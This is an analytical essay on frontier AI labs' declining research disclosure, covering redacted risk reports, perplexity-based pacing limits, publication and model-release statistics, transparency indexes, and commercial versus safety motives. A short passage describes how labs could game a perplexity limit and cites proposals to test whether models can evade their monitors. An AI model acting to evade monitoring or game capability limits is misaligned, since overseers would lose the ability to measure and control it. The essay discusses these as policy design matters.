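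A redaction can change a reader's impression even when the published text is accurate, as an earlier case shows. In August, Anthropic wrote in its public risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version that METR was allowed to read. In that version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. Someone who read only the public version could easily have imagined a much smaller number. Outsiders need this figure to judge whether a hard takeoff is becoming more likely, which is why small differences in wording can matter.

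### Publishing figures so that rivals can agree on limits

On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a measurement that labs had rarely shared: how well each generation of OpenAI's models predicted text before reinforcement learning. The measure is called perplexity. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)),

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity. The exponent, without the final step of raising e to that power, is the loss that OpenAI had forecast for GPT-4.

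Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers agree on limits, based partly on this measure, that they would not cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. He acknowledged that the figures gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" but thought the urgent need for shared safety measures outweighed this. In the rule for withholding, he was counting a better chance that rivals would agree to slow down as a new part of B, the benefit of publishing.

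The disclosure was valuable and did OpenAI little competitive harm. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then improved sharply from GPT-5.3 onwards. If differences in measurement did not distort the curve, competitors could infer that most of OpenAI's earlier progress came from later stages of training and that the first stage was now producing gains again. The disclosure did not reveal what OpenAI had changed.

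On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman turned the idea into a broader proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to prove that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could rise as safety methods improved. They argued that shared rules would keep cautious labs from being left behind. Constantin pointed out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

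A shared limit would also cap any lab's lead, since the leader would have to stop there while others caught up. A lab that feared a rival's decisive advantage would welcome that, and a lab that had fallen behind would welcome it for commercial reasons. Anthropic had the highest-scoring public model at the time, so OpenAI might have gained from the limit, although OpenAI's unreleased models may have been ahead.

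Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, supported a limit but found it easy to game. For example, a company could train an excellent model that never used the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to any token containing one, so its measured perplexity would be infinite and it would seem very weak. Auditors would catch this trick but might miss subtler ones. They also worried that labs would keep inventing better training methods that they could not yet use. Someone could leak or steal those methods, or a lab could break the agreement and use them to leap ahead. The limit would therefore give labs more secrets to guard, unless it also restricted research.

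Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's own curve on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), writing that he was "responding in kind" to Pachocki and was eager to work on shared measures. Each lab measured its models on its own data and in its own units, so readers could compare the curves' shapes but could not tell from them which lab was ahead.

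Kaplan used OpenAI's figures to argue that loss alone was a poor basis for a limit. The table lists the losses of four OpenAI models beside their scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index (Faisal, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, 2026).

| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
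| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. o3's advantage came from reinforcement learning, and Kaplan warned that a limit on loss would push labs to rely more heavily on that method. He preferred to combine a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors inside the labs would verify the results for models that outsiders cannot use.

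The same day, another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, revealed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, far less than outsiders had assumed. In October Anthropic had named computing power as an example of what it could not share. The new figure is only an upper bound, about 300 times what OpenAI used for GPT-3, but competitors can infer from it that better methods had mattered more than larger budgets. If the figure covers every stage of training, most of the 2026 models also fall below the threshold in California's law, and the law did not require Anthropic to publish a report on them.

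## What the counts of papers, models and disclosures show, 2014–2026

OpenAI, Google and Meta each stopped sharing things they had once shared freely, but a few well-known cases are not enough to establish a trend. Readers noticed the gaps in the GPT-4 report partly because such gaps were still unusual. Several research groups have since counted papers, models and disclosures across many developers, and these counts can be used to examine what fell, by how much and since when. The counts stop in 2025 or earlier, so they don't cover the restricted models and new disclosures of 2026.

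### A smaller share of a much larger field

The largest count, in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026), covers 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. The researchers used a language model to identify which papers had at least one author who worked for a company. They checked 160 papers by hand and found that the model had classified affiliation correctly about 96 percent of the time. The share of papers with an industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and had fallen noticeably by 2024.

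A falling share does not have to mean fewer papers. Suppose a lab publishes 100 of the 2,000 papers at a conference and, some years later, 150 of 12,000. It is publishing half as much again, but its share has dropped from 5 percent to 1.25 percent. If s is the lab's share and T is the total number of papers, the lab's output N changes by

N₂/N₁ = (s₂/s₁) × (T₂/T₁),

so its output falls only if its share shrinks faster than the conference grows. This is the denominator problem, and it affects most statistics about companies' retreat from publishing.

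The five conferences grew tenfold, from 1,206 papers in 2014 to 12,026 in 2024. They published 3,620 papers in 2018 and 6,616 in 2021. For the number of industry papers to have fallen by 2024, industry's share would have to have dropped by more than about 70 percent since 2018, or about 45 percent since 2021. Coakley and colleagues write that the number of industry papers has declined since the peak, but their evidence is a fall in industry's share, and companies may have published at least as many papers at these conferences in 2024 as in 2021.

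"Industry" is also a much wider group than the frontier labs. A paper counts if one of its authors works for a bank or a carmaker, even if everyone else is at a university. Growth elsewhere could therefore mask a steep fall at OpenAI or Google, or the reverse.

In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) classified papers by who funded them rather than who employed their authors. They used Scopus, a database of scientific publications, to find which of about 49,800 papers from ten conferences acknowledged company funding. Company-funded papers made up 0.6 percent of the total in 1998, 4 percent in 2016, 11 percent in 2020 and 9 percent in 2022. From 2020 to 2022, the share fell by 14 percent of its 2020 level, or only one or two percentage points.

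Their data end in 2022, so they show that this decline started before ChatGPT but not what happened afterwards. The number of papers funded by companies may not have fallen. The five conferences that Coakley and colleagues studied grew by 18 percent between 2020 and 2022. If the ten conferences grew at the same rate, companies would have funded about 2 percent more papers than before, even with a 14 percent smaller share.

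Acknowledgements are also an indirect measure of what labs disclose about their own work. A Google employee may not acknowledge the company for their salary, while a university team with a small Google grant probably will acknowledge it. Gnewuch and Ruas left out NeurIPS, the largest of the five conferences in the other study, because their version of Scopus did not include it.

### More code in the papers that remain

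Conference papers became much more open over the same decade. Coakley and colleagues found that the share of empirical papers that both provided code and used a public dataset rose from 11 percent in 2014 to 64 percent in 2024, while the share that did neither fell from 29 to 4 percent. This improvement began before the conferences introduced checklists on code and data, and the checklists did not clearly speed it up.

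The study also estimates how many of the papers an independent team could reproduce. In an earlier experiment, researchers had reproduced 86 percent of papers that came with both code and data, and 33 percent of those with data alone. If b is the share of papers with both and d is the share with data only, the estimated rate is

R = 0.86b + 0.33d.

R rose from 28 percent in 2014 to about 64 percent in 2024, when b was 64 percent and d was 27 percent. The rise is convincing because code sharing increased so much, but the level is very uncertain because the 86 percent comes from six successes in seven attempts and the 33 percent from five in fifteen. If one more of the seven attempts had failed, the 2024 estimate would have been about 55 percent.

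Industry papers improved too. The researchers compared academic and industry papers on seven items, such as code, datasets and hardware, separately for each conference and year. Academic papers did better in most comparisons until 2017, and industry papers have since 2018. Over the whole period, industry papers came out ahead 200 times and academic papers 177 times, a difference that could be due to chance. Even in 2024, academic papers were more likely to provide code at most of the conferences, while industry papers more often explained how the data was divided for training and testing.

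Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies may now send to conferences mainly the work that no longer gives them a competitive edge. If so, secrecy could make the published record look more open. For example, a company that used to publish 100 papers, 50 of them with code, might now withhold the 40 most valuable, including 15 that would have come with code. It would then publish 60 papers, 35 of them with code, so its code-sharing rate would rise from 50 to 58 percent even though it shared less than before.

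The language model checked only whether a paper linked to its code, not whether the link worked or the code was complete. More importantly, most conference papers do not describe a frontier model, so the rise from 11 to 64 percent is good news about AI research in general but is compatible with growing secrecy at the few labs with the most capable systems.

### Company papers among the most cited

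Counting every paper equally gives a paper on a minor improvement the same weight as the transformer paper. Citation counts can roughly correct for this. In the data that Gnewuch and Ruas collected for 2018 to 2022, the median company-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or non-profit funding and 10 for papers with no declared funding. Companies' influence was not shrinking by the end of that period, although their share of papers was.

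A different pattern appears after 2022. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, lists the 100 most-cited AI publications of each year. Companies working without partners from other sectors produced 17 of them in 2021, 19 in 2022 and only 6 in 2024. Because the list always has 100 entries, the growth of the field cannot automatically lower the companies' share, though it does mean that each paper has more competitors for a place.

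Some of the fall may come from how the report sorts papers. It counts a paper written jointly by a company and a university as a collaboration, not as an industry paper. Google contributed to seven of the most-cited papers of 2024, but the report counts only six industry papers in total, so at least one of Google's must have been a collaboration. Companies may also have released important work in places that publication databases don't cover. Even so, a drop of two thirds in two years is the best statistical sign that companies began to publish less of their most influential research after ChatGPT's release.

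### Startups that have never led a paper

For a July 2026 preprint, the metascientist John Ioannidis and colleagues identified all 317 private AI companies that had been valued at more than $1 billion at any time from 1998 to 2025, according to Xu's account in *China Science Daily* (2026). They then searched for journal articles, conference papers, reviews and preprints with a first or corresponding author from one of these companies, since those positions usually indicate a leading role.

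They found 2,077 publications, of which 1,389 had passed peer review. More than half of the companies had none. Together the companies accounted for about 0.1% of AI papers published in 2025. In 2015, Ioannidis drew attention to the lack of peer-reviewed research behind the blood-testing company Theranos. In an article excerpted by Roughly Daily, he called the absence of documentation in AI "a very weird paradox" for a field that is supposed to be reshaping science.

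Among the companies that published, the top 5 percent, or about 16 companies, received more than 90 percent of the citations, and OpenAI alone received nearly 40 percent. Yet only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had led five or more of the papers. OpenAI's share of citations is weak evidence that it is still open about its research, because old papers keep collecting citations. Much of the total could come from work it published when it shared more.

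The study shows how little these companies have published, but it doesn't show a decline, because a startup that has never led a paper has not stopped publishing. Many valuable AI companies build products on other people's models and may have little research to report. The sample leaves out Google, Meta and Microsoft because they are publicly traded.

Some researchers who commented on the findings were not surprised. Nur Ahmed of the University of Arkansas pointed out that a drug company can publish a discovery and still protect it with a patent, whereas an AI company usually gains little by revealing a technical advance. Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta said the transformer is the standard cautionary example, because Google patented parts of the design but nobody pays Google for it.

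### From conference papers to company blogs

Ioannidis and colleagues did not count blog posts or technical reports, where AI companies now announce much of their work. OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper in the NeurIPS proceedings in 2020 but put its GPT-4 report on its own website, and Meta released its LLaMA paper as a preprint. Any count of conference papers falls when companies make this move, even if they disclose as much as they would have in a conference paper.

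Companies have several reasons to prefer publishing through their own channels, even if they have not become more secretive. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, cited by Xu, says that peer review can take months or years, while startups work much faster. Gnewuch and Ruas add that the COVID-19 pandemic made preprints a normal way to publish quickly, that companies were cutting costs, and that well-known labs no longer need a conference to get attention.

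Ghosh thought where a company publishes mattered less than whether it releases enough code, data or weights for others to check the results and build on them. Announcements made outside conferences can differ greatly in how much they disclose, and a study limited to conference papers would miss them. Competitors learned little more from OpenAI's blog post on o1 than that a training method existed, whereas DeepSeek's paper on R1 described one.

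Still, the move to blogs removes some outside checks. Reviewers can ask for missing details before a paper appears, and journals have procedures for correcting or retracting mistakes. A company that publishes on its own site decides what to include and whether to correct it, so a lab can more easily withhold a method and still get publicity for the result.

### Models without training code

Counts of models reflect the frontier labs' activity more directly than counts of papers do. Epoch AI keeps a list of notable models, which qualify by advancing the state of the art, being historically important or being highly cited. Stanford HAI used the list to chart how developers released each model and whether they released the training code, the program that turns data and computing power into a finished model. The yearly figures below come from those charts.

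| Year | Notable models | Without training code | Share without training code | Available through an API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 50 | 25 | 50% | fewer than 20 |
| 2021 | 78 | 38 | 49% | fewer than 20 |
| 2022 | 91 | 54 | 59% | fewer than 20 |
| 2023 | 119 | 76 | 64% | 20 |
| 2024 | 98 | 80 | 82% | 30 |
| 2025 | 95 | 80 | 84% | 45 |

The denominator problem does not explain this decline, because developers released training code for fewer models, not just for a smaller share of them. Subtracting the models without training code from the total leaves at most 43 models released with it in 2023, 18 in 2024 and 15 in 2025. Only four of the 15 models in 2025 had fully open-source training code, and the rest came with restrictions or had an unclear status.

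The share without training code had already risen by 10 points in 2022, before ChatGPT could have had much influence. The largest increase came in 2024, after the labs had been competing over chatbots for a year and OpenAI and Google had both tightened their rules.

The share of notable models released through an API rose from 17 percent in 2023 to 47 percent in 2025. This rise is harder to interpret, because an API-only model is less open than one anyone can download but more open than one its developer describes in a paper and never lets anyone use. When Google began to sell access to Gemini, for example, outsiders could use its models more easily but had less access to its research.

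The list may exaggerate the trend. Epoch AI counts releases, so a lab that launches a new version every few weeks counts for more than one that launches a single large model. OpenAI had 19 of the 95 notable models in 2025, Google 12 and Anthropic 7. Together, these three companies, which mostly keep their weights private, made up 40 percent of the list. Only one model came from a university working alone. Academic models can also get onto the list by being widely cited, but those from 2025 have had little time to collect citations, so the share with training code may rise a little as Epoch AI adds models to recent years.

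OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter count, dataset size or training duration of several of their largest models. Reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, but Stanford HAI warns that actual models have probably kept growing.

Researchers can still estimate the computing power used in training from a developer's hardware, the model's design and data, or its test scores. These estimates can be badly wrong, as they were for most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

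### What the transparency scores measure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores each developer on 100 questions about its main model, with one point for each adequate public answer. The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 40 in December 2025. Both the rise and the fall partly reflect how the researchers collected information.

In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 questions. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, again asked for reports but had to gather information themselves for six of the 13 companies, including Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher. Some of the fall in scores may therefore reflect companies not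 submitting reports, which is a small retreat from openness but different from hiding a training method. The researchers also rewrote many questions and added four companies, all of which scored in the bottom half.

Following the same companies avoids the last of these problems. Six that took part in both 2024 and 2025 lost points:

| Company | Points lost, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| Mistral | 37 |
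| Meta | 29 |
| OpenAI | 14 |
| Google | 6 |
| Anthropic | 5 |
| Amazon | 2 |

Mistral fell from 55 to 18 and Meta from 60 to 31, together accounting for 66 of the 93 points lost. Both were known for releasing model weights. The losses at Google, Anthropic and Amazon are small enough that the new questions might explain them. Other companies' scores rose. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, went from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025, and IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, but neither is a frontier lab.

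A company can score high on this index while keeping its most valuable methods secret, because the total score covers much more than how the company built its model. In 2025, 34 questions concerned the resources and methods behind the model, including water use and the company's organisational chart. The rest concerned the model's properties, release, use and effects. Anthropic received credit on almost every question that OpenAI did, and on several that OpenAI did not, although Anthropic keeps its capabilities research private as a matter of policy.

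Scores by topic are more useful for this reason. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) gives them for the first edition, and the table shows how four of the ten developers scored on six topics.

| Topic | Meta (Llama 2) | OpenAI (GPT-4) | Google (PaLM 2) | Anthropic (Claude 2) | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 40% | 20% | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Computing power | 57% | 14% | 14% | 0% | 17% |
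| Methods | 75% | 50% | 75% | 75% | 48% |
| Capabilities | 60% | 100% | 80% | 80% | 62% |
| Risks | 57% | 57% | 29% | 29% | 24% |
| Safeguards | 60% | 60% | 40% | 40% | 26% |

OpenAI answered every question about what GPT-4 could do and one in seven about the computing power used to build it. The scores for methods look high because the questions are basic. They cover the stages and goals of training and access to the code, and a company can describe the stages without explaining how to carry them out.

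Training data and computing power were still among the most opaque topics in 2025. The researchers launched the index seven months after the GPT-4 report, when OpenAI had already stopped disclosing the details it gave for GPT-3, so the index doesn't capture what may have been the largest single drop in technical disclosure. It does capture some later drops, such as the one at AI21 Labs. In 2024 the company disclosed the number of operations used to train its model (6 × 10²³), the energy used and the carbon emitted. In 2025 it disclosed none of these, though it was among the three most transparent companies.

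Wan and colleagues noticed that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were all in the middle of the ranking. They suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have little reason to aim for a high one.

### Open weights, undisclosed data

Developers of downloadable models have become less open about one ingredient in particular. Longpre and colleagues used trained annotators to examine 2,875 of the most popular models on Hugging Face, which together account for about half of the site's downloads, and weighted each model by its number of downloads.

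| Training data | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed and available | 79.3% | 58.5% | 53.5% | 39.8% |
| Not disclosed | 9.8% | 23.4% | 31.6% | 43.1% |

The steepest fall, 21 points, came in 2023. In 2025, for the first time, people downloaded more models with undisclosed data than models with available data.

The share of downloads going to models with disclosed data could have fallen even if every developer had kept its policy unchanged, because users were also choosing different kinds of models. These figures therefore don't measure how secretive each developer became. Up to 2022, most downloads were of small systems that classify text or images or help with searches, and researchers had trained many of them on well-known public datasets. After that, models that generate text and pictures became more popular, and the average downloaded model grew from 215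 million to 20.8 billion parameters. Companies' share of downloads fell from 69 to 37 percent, while individual users' share rose from 17 to 39 percent. Many of those users upload adapted versions of other people's models.

Stanford HAI reports that model uploads to Hugging Face more than tripled between 2023 and 2025. This growth rules out a general retreat from sharing weights, but it is weak evidence about the best models, because most of the uploads are minor variations that few people use.

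### Which kinds of sharing declined

The clearest decline was in technical disclosure. In 2023 OpenAI withheld the kinds of technical details that it had published in 2020, the number of notable models released with training code fell by more than half after 2023, and the largest American labs stopped reporting parameter counts. These findings come from sources with different weaknesses, and neither the growth of the field nor the move to blogs can explain all of them.

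The evidence on research papers is weaker. Companies' share of conference papers has fallen since about 2020, but the number of papers they publish may not have fallen. The drop among the most-cited papers suggests that companies became more selective about what they published, which would fit Google's 2023 rules and DeepMind's later embargo.

People can download more models than ever, and more are available through an API. But the leading American labs mostly kept their best weights private, while Chinese developers released theirs. Averages across hundreds of models don't show this difference, which matters more for competition at the frontier than the total number of models does.

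No source measures the importance of what labs withhold. If Google had withheld only the transformer paper in 2017, its paper count would have fallen by one. A six-month embargo may only move a paper to the next year's conference, leaving the long-run total unchanged even if the idea was most valuable during the delay. Citation counts can't measure the importance of withheld work either, because researchers can't cite a paper that was never released.

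A rival's publication sometimes hints at how long secrecy could have protected a lab's lead. DeepSeek's paper on R1 suggests that secrecy about how to train a reasoning model could have protected OpenAI for only a few months after it released o1. But such evidence exists only for ideas that someone else finds and publishes. None of these counts would include a method that one lab discovered and no other lab has matched, which is the kind that a lab hoping for a decisive lead would most want to hide.

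## How much belief, commerce and safety each explain

Frontier labs have disclosed much less about how they build their models since 2023, usually for commercial or safety reasons, by their own account. A winner-take-all belief could lie behind either kind of reason. Four tests help to separate the motives:

- **Timing:** did a lab change its policy when its leaders changed their minds about AI, or when it had something to sell?
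- **Content:** is the withheld material dangerous, profitable, or merely useful to a rival that is catching up?
- **Comparison:** do labs with similar beliefs act alike, and do companies without such beliefs also become secretive?
- **Candour:** do a lab's private documents give the same reasons as its public ones?

Companies in many other industries cut back on published science long before AI labs did, so ordinary business reasons might be enough to explain why the labs now publish less.

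### Why other companies published less science

Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2020), in *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research*, traced 800,000 publications by American public companies from 1980 to 2015. They started from a trade-off. Research makes a company's own inventions cheaper, but once the company publishes it, rivals' inventions become cheaper too. More research therefore pays only if

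savings on the company's own inventions − profits lost to better-informed rivals > cost of the research.

Arora and colleagues counted citations to a company's papers from its own patents and from rivals' patents. Companies published more when their own inventors used their papers, and less when rivals used them. Roughly two citations from a company's own patents offset three from rivals' patents.

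Over the period, rivals' patents became about 350 percent more likely to cite a company's science, and the company's own patents about 150 percent more likely. Publications fell by about 60 percent relative to sales. Arora and colleagues estimated that rivals' growing use could account for about half the decline in publications, though they did not claim to have proved causation. Their estimate is probably too high because they multiplied 350 percent by 0.146, the percentage by which publications fell when rivals' citations rose by 1 percent, and this method is accurate only for small changes. Compounding the same figure over a 4.5-fold rise gives 4.5^(−0.146) ≈ 0.80, a fall of 20 percent.

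Patents affect how much a company loses by publishing. The decline was smallest in the life sciences, where patents are strongest, perhaps because rivals there can do less with what they read. AI is close to the opposite case, since companies gain little by revealing technical advances, as Nur Ahmed pointed out in Xu's article. An AI company that sees competitors building products from its papers therefore has good reason to stop publishing, whatever it believes about superintelligence.

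The parallel between frontier labs and the decline of corporate science from 1980 to 2006 is limited, because those companies mostly did less science, while frontier labs do a great deal of research and keep more of it to themselves. *The decline of science in corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2018) found that changes in publication practices were unlikely to be the main cause of the earlier decline. An earlier version of the paper, *Killing the Golden Goose?* (2015), linked the decline to globalisation and to companies narrowing their range of business.

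Commerce can also explain why AI companies once published so much. *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* (Albergotti, 2024) described how companies lured academics with large salaries and a promise that they could keep publishing. *Bread Upon the Waters* (Shvadron, 2025) examined another reason to publish, the value to companies of outside research that builds on their papers. *Publishing to Coordinate* (Jiao, Zhang and Zheng, 2025) proposed that a company's AI papers also help its suppliers adopt the technology.

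Data may have protected these companies while they published. In a thesis on data as a source of competitive advantage, Hartmann proposed that this advantage partly explains why corporate AI research grew while other corporate science declined. A search company could publish an algorithm and still be the only one with billions of searches to apply it to. Once companies began selling access to their models, a detailed paper helped competitors copy the product. On this account, profit explains both why the companies published in 2017 and why they stopped in 2023.

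### Google and the transformer

Google's 2017 paper on the transformer, "Attention Is All You Need", is the standard example of what a company can lose by publishing. Many earlier language systems processed text one word after another. The transformer relates all the words in a passage to one another at once, so developers can train it efficiently on many chips. The paper described the design well enough for other teams to build their own, and nobody pays Google for its patents on parts of it. OpenAI used the design for the first GPT model a year later.

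In February 2023, Jeff Dean announced stricter publishing rules at Google and said OpenAI had kept up with the company by reading its papers, according to the *Washington Post* report summarised in Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*. Two years later, a DeepMind researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now," according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025).

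It is less clear that Google lost its lead because of the paper. Google had the transformer first and had its own chatbots, but it was slower than OpenAI to offer one to the public. It might not have kept the transformer secret for long anyway, because the inventors could change jobs. Axios noted that Noam Shazeer, who left Google for OpenAI in June 2026, was one of the paper's authors. Google also benefited from what outsiders learned about the transformer. Stricter publication rules have not kept Google in front either. In August 2026 Fortune (2026) described it as playing catch-up "for the second time in just four years", though it might have been further behind if it had kept publishing everything.

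"Attention Is All You Need" tested the transformer mainly on translation in 2017. Few people could have guessed how much the transformer would be worth, so V looked small in the rule for withholding. Google began to regret its openness after a competitor had built a popular product, as an ordinary company would.

### Did policy follow beliefs or products?

Before ChatGPT, Google was cautious about releasing products. Four weeks before the launch, research executive Zoubin Ghahramani said in an interview that it would not be responsible to let people produce material in bulk "without any controls" (Fortune, 2023). At an antitrust trial in 2023, the US Justice Department argued that Google stopped hesitating and declared an internal "code red" once Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and its plans for ChatGPT in Bing became public (Fortune, 2023). The department was accusing Google of monopoly, so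 it had an interest in showing that competition spurred the company to act.

Google reversed two policies within months. It launched the kind of product it had previously withheld as unsafe, and began holding back the kind of paper it had always published. A commercial threat explains both changes, while growing concern about safety could explain only the decision to hold back papers.

Belief is harder to rule out, because ChatGPT also changed what people expected of AI. Björkegren noted that forecasters moved their dates for AGI earlier as the major models were released. In May 2023 Demis Hassabis said that human-level AI could be a few years away. If a launch threatens a company's revenue and shortens its leaders' timelines in the same month, it is impossible to tell from the launch alone which of the two they responded to. But Google's new rule delayed papers only until product teams had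 used the findings, which suggests a commercial motive.

OpenAI's lasting restrictions also coincided with products. It kept GPT-3's weights private when it launched its first commercial API, and it withheld details about GPT-4 after releasing ChatGPT. Its earlier secrecy about the scaling results is an exception, since it had nothing to sell at the time.

Anthropic fits the commercial pattern least well. It kept its first Claude in-house in 2022, although releasing it could have brought in customers. Meta's beliefs and business changed at almost the same time. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence was in sight, and within a year Meta was selling access to a model whose weights it kept private.

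### What the labs hide

Most technical secrets are useless to a criminal. The table shows what an outsider could do with six things labs have withheld.

| Withheld item | Help to someone who wants to do harm | Help to a company selling a substitute | Help in building the next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 weights, 2019 | Some | Little | Little |
| OpenAI's scaling results, 2019–20 | None directly | Little at the time | Large |
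| GPT-4's size, data and training method, 2023 | Little | Large | Large |
| o1's raw reasoning, 2024 | Some | Large | Large |
| Access to Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Large | Some | Some |
| Evidence cut from METR's report on Anthropic, 2026 | Little | Some | Probably large |

Safety is the natural explanation for restricting GPT-2 and Mythos Preview. It explains most of the other items only if faster progress is itself dangerous, as Anthropic argued in 2023. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the reporters whose findings Xu relayed that AI research could speed the arrival of models with serious social and safety problems whether or not companies published it. If so, a lab that hides its methods but keeps using them to build stronger models removes only part of the danger.

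The content test separates belief from commerce less well, because a method that helps a rival build a better model also helps it take customers. How long a lab keeps the method secret is better evidence, and DeepMind's six-month embargo fits a product launch better than a race for a decisive lead.

### Do labs with the same beliefs act alike?

Believing that the stakes are enormous does not by itself make a lab secretive. DeepMind set out to build AGI and published freely for years. OpenAI's founders feared that the first developer of AGI might become a dictator, yet they promised to share their work.

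A lab can also withhold research without believing in a decisive first-mover advantage. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing its training compute between 2024 and 2025, although it was not a frontier lab and had no decisive lead to protect. Many AI startups have never led a paper, which shows that a company can share almost nothing without holding any theory about superintelligence.

Beliefs may explain more of the differences between close competitors. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell similar services to similar customers, and all three keep their best models' weights private. But OpenAI and Google have released smaller open-weight models, and Anthropic has not. Business interests alone do not readily explain this difference, since Anthropic could also have used a small free model to attract developers. Its stronger fear of speeding up AI, or of releasing weights that nobody can recall, is a better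 explanation.

### What bond prices can and cannot show

Market prices, like executives' statements, can be used to study beliefs. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren examined US bond yields around 47 model releases from late 2022 to 2025, 23 with open weights and 24 closed. In economic theory, people have less reason to save if they expect either great abundance or human extinction, so long-term interest rates should rise when either becomes more likely.

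Björkegren tracked bond yields from 15 trading days before each model release to 15 after it. The 30-year Treasury yield fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open ones. There was no clear effect across all releases combined. Neither the models' quality nor their distance from the best model explained the difference, nor did whether an open model's developer was Chinese.

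If the theory is right, closed releases made extreme futures seem less likely to investors, while open releases made them seem more likely. This would be surprising if investors saw each closed model as a step towards one lab dominating the world. Björkegren also offered other explanations. For example, companies might borrow more to invest in AI when they can download a model and run it themselves.

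The sample is also small for such a complicated pattern. The study uses 47 windows of 31 trading days each within a period of roughly 700 trading days, so an average day falls in about two windows, and the method assumes that the effects of different releases add up. Technology companies' share prices would be a more direct test of whether investors expect one lasting winner, but those results were too noisy to interpret. The study suggests that investors may see open and closed models as economically different, but bond traders do not decide what labs publish, so it is not evidence of why OpenAI or Google became more secretive.

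### Private reasons and public ones

OpenAI's private and public reasons for withholding research matched fairly well at first, since Ilya Sutskever's January 2016 email and the 2018 Charter both cited safety. They diverged over the scaling results, which the company privately saw as a competitive advantage. By 2023, Sutskever was saying publicly that competition was a bigger reason than safety.

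Google's reasons also converged over time. At first, DeepMind responded to reports of its embargo by stressing its commitment to publishing, but in January 2026 Hassabis told Albergotti that AI had entered "the era of full commercialization".

Anthropic's record is the most mixed. In 2023 it told the public that its secrecy was for safety, but told investors that the leaders would soon be too far ahead to catch. In 2024 the journalist Albergotti wrote that Anthropic was withholding its capabilities findings "for competitive purposes". The phrase is his, and it could mean that Anthropic was protecting its own position or trying not to fuel a race. In the same article, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark treated the secrecy as a drawback. He wanted large public investment in computing for universities because otherwise a narrow group would hold "insights that are hard to publish".

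Anthropic and OpenAI also publicly praised evaluators' independence while seeking control over their reports, as Stan described. But private evidence does not always reveal a more selfish motive. In November 2026, staff at both companies anonymously shared fears about unreleased models, which suggests that the safety concerns were more than public messaging, at least among employees.

The candour test depends on which private reasoning becomes public. Outsiders can read much of OpenAI's early correspondence, but they know about Google's and Anthropic's private reasoning mainly from leaks and anonymous staff. People may also tailor private explanations to their audience. A manager explaining a new rule to researchers, for example, may choose the reason they will resent least.

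### What commerce does not explain

The January 2016 emails are the best evidence that commerce alone doesn't explain why labs withhold research, because OpenAI's founders agreed to become secretive eventually before they had any sales to protect. But Sutskever wanted secrecy for safety in a hard takeoff, not to keep OpenAI ahead.

A person can expect a hard takeoff and favour secrecy without wanting their own lab to dominate. The founders' plan shows that beliefs about very advanced AI shaped their thinking about publication, but it does not show that those beliefs caused the restrictions of 2020 and 2023.

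Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is a purer case, because it has published nothing and sold nothing since 2024. Investors can still back a company without sales for ordinary financial reasons. In a GeekWire column, Etzioni compared AI companies that have high valuations and no products to biotechnology startups. About 80 percent of the biotechnology companies that went public in 2021 had no revenue. One study of 319 biotechnology companies that went public between 1997 and 2016 found that they created more than $100 billion in net value for shareholders, although over half of them failed.

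Weak patents make SSI's silence look even more ordinary, because an AI startup's ideas may be worth little once others have read them. But unlike a biotechnology company, which cannot sell an unfinished drug, an AI lab can earn money from models that fall far short of superintelligence, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all do. SSI chose to give up that income, so it remains the best example of a lab acting on something close to a winner-take-all belief.

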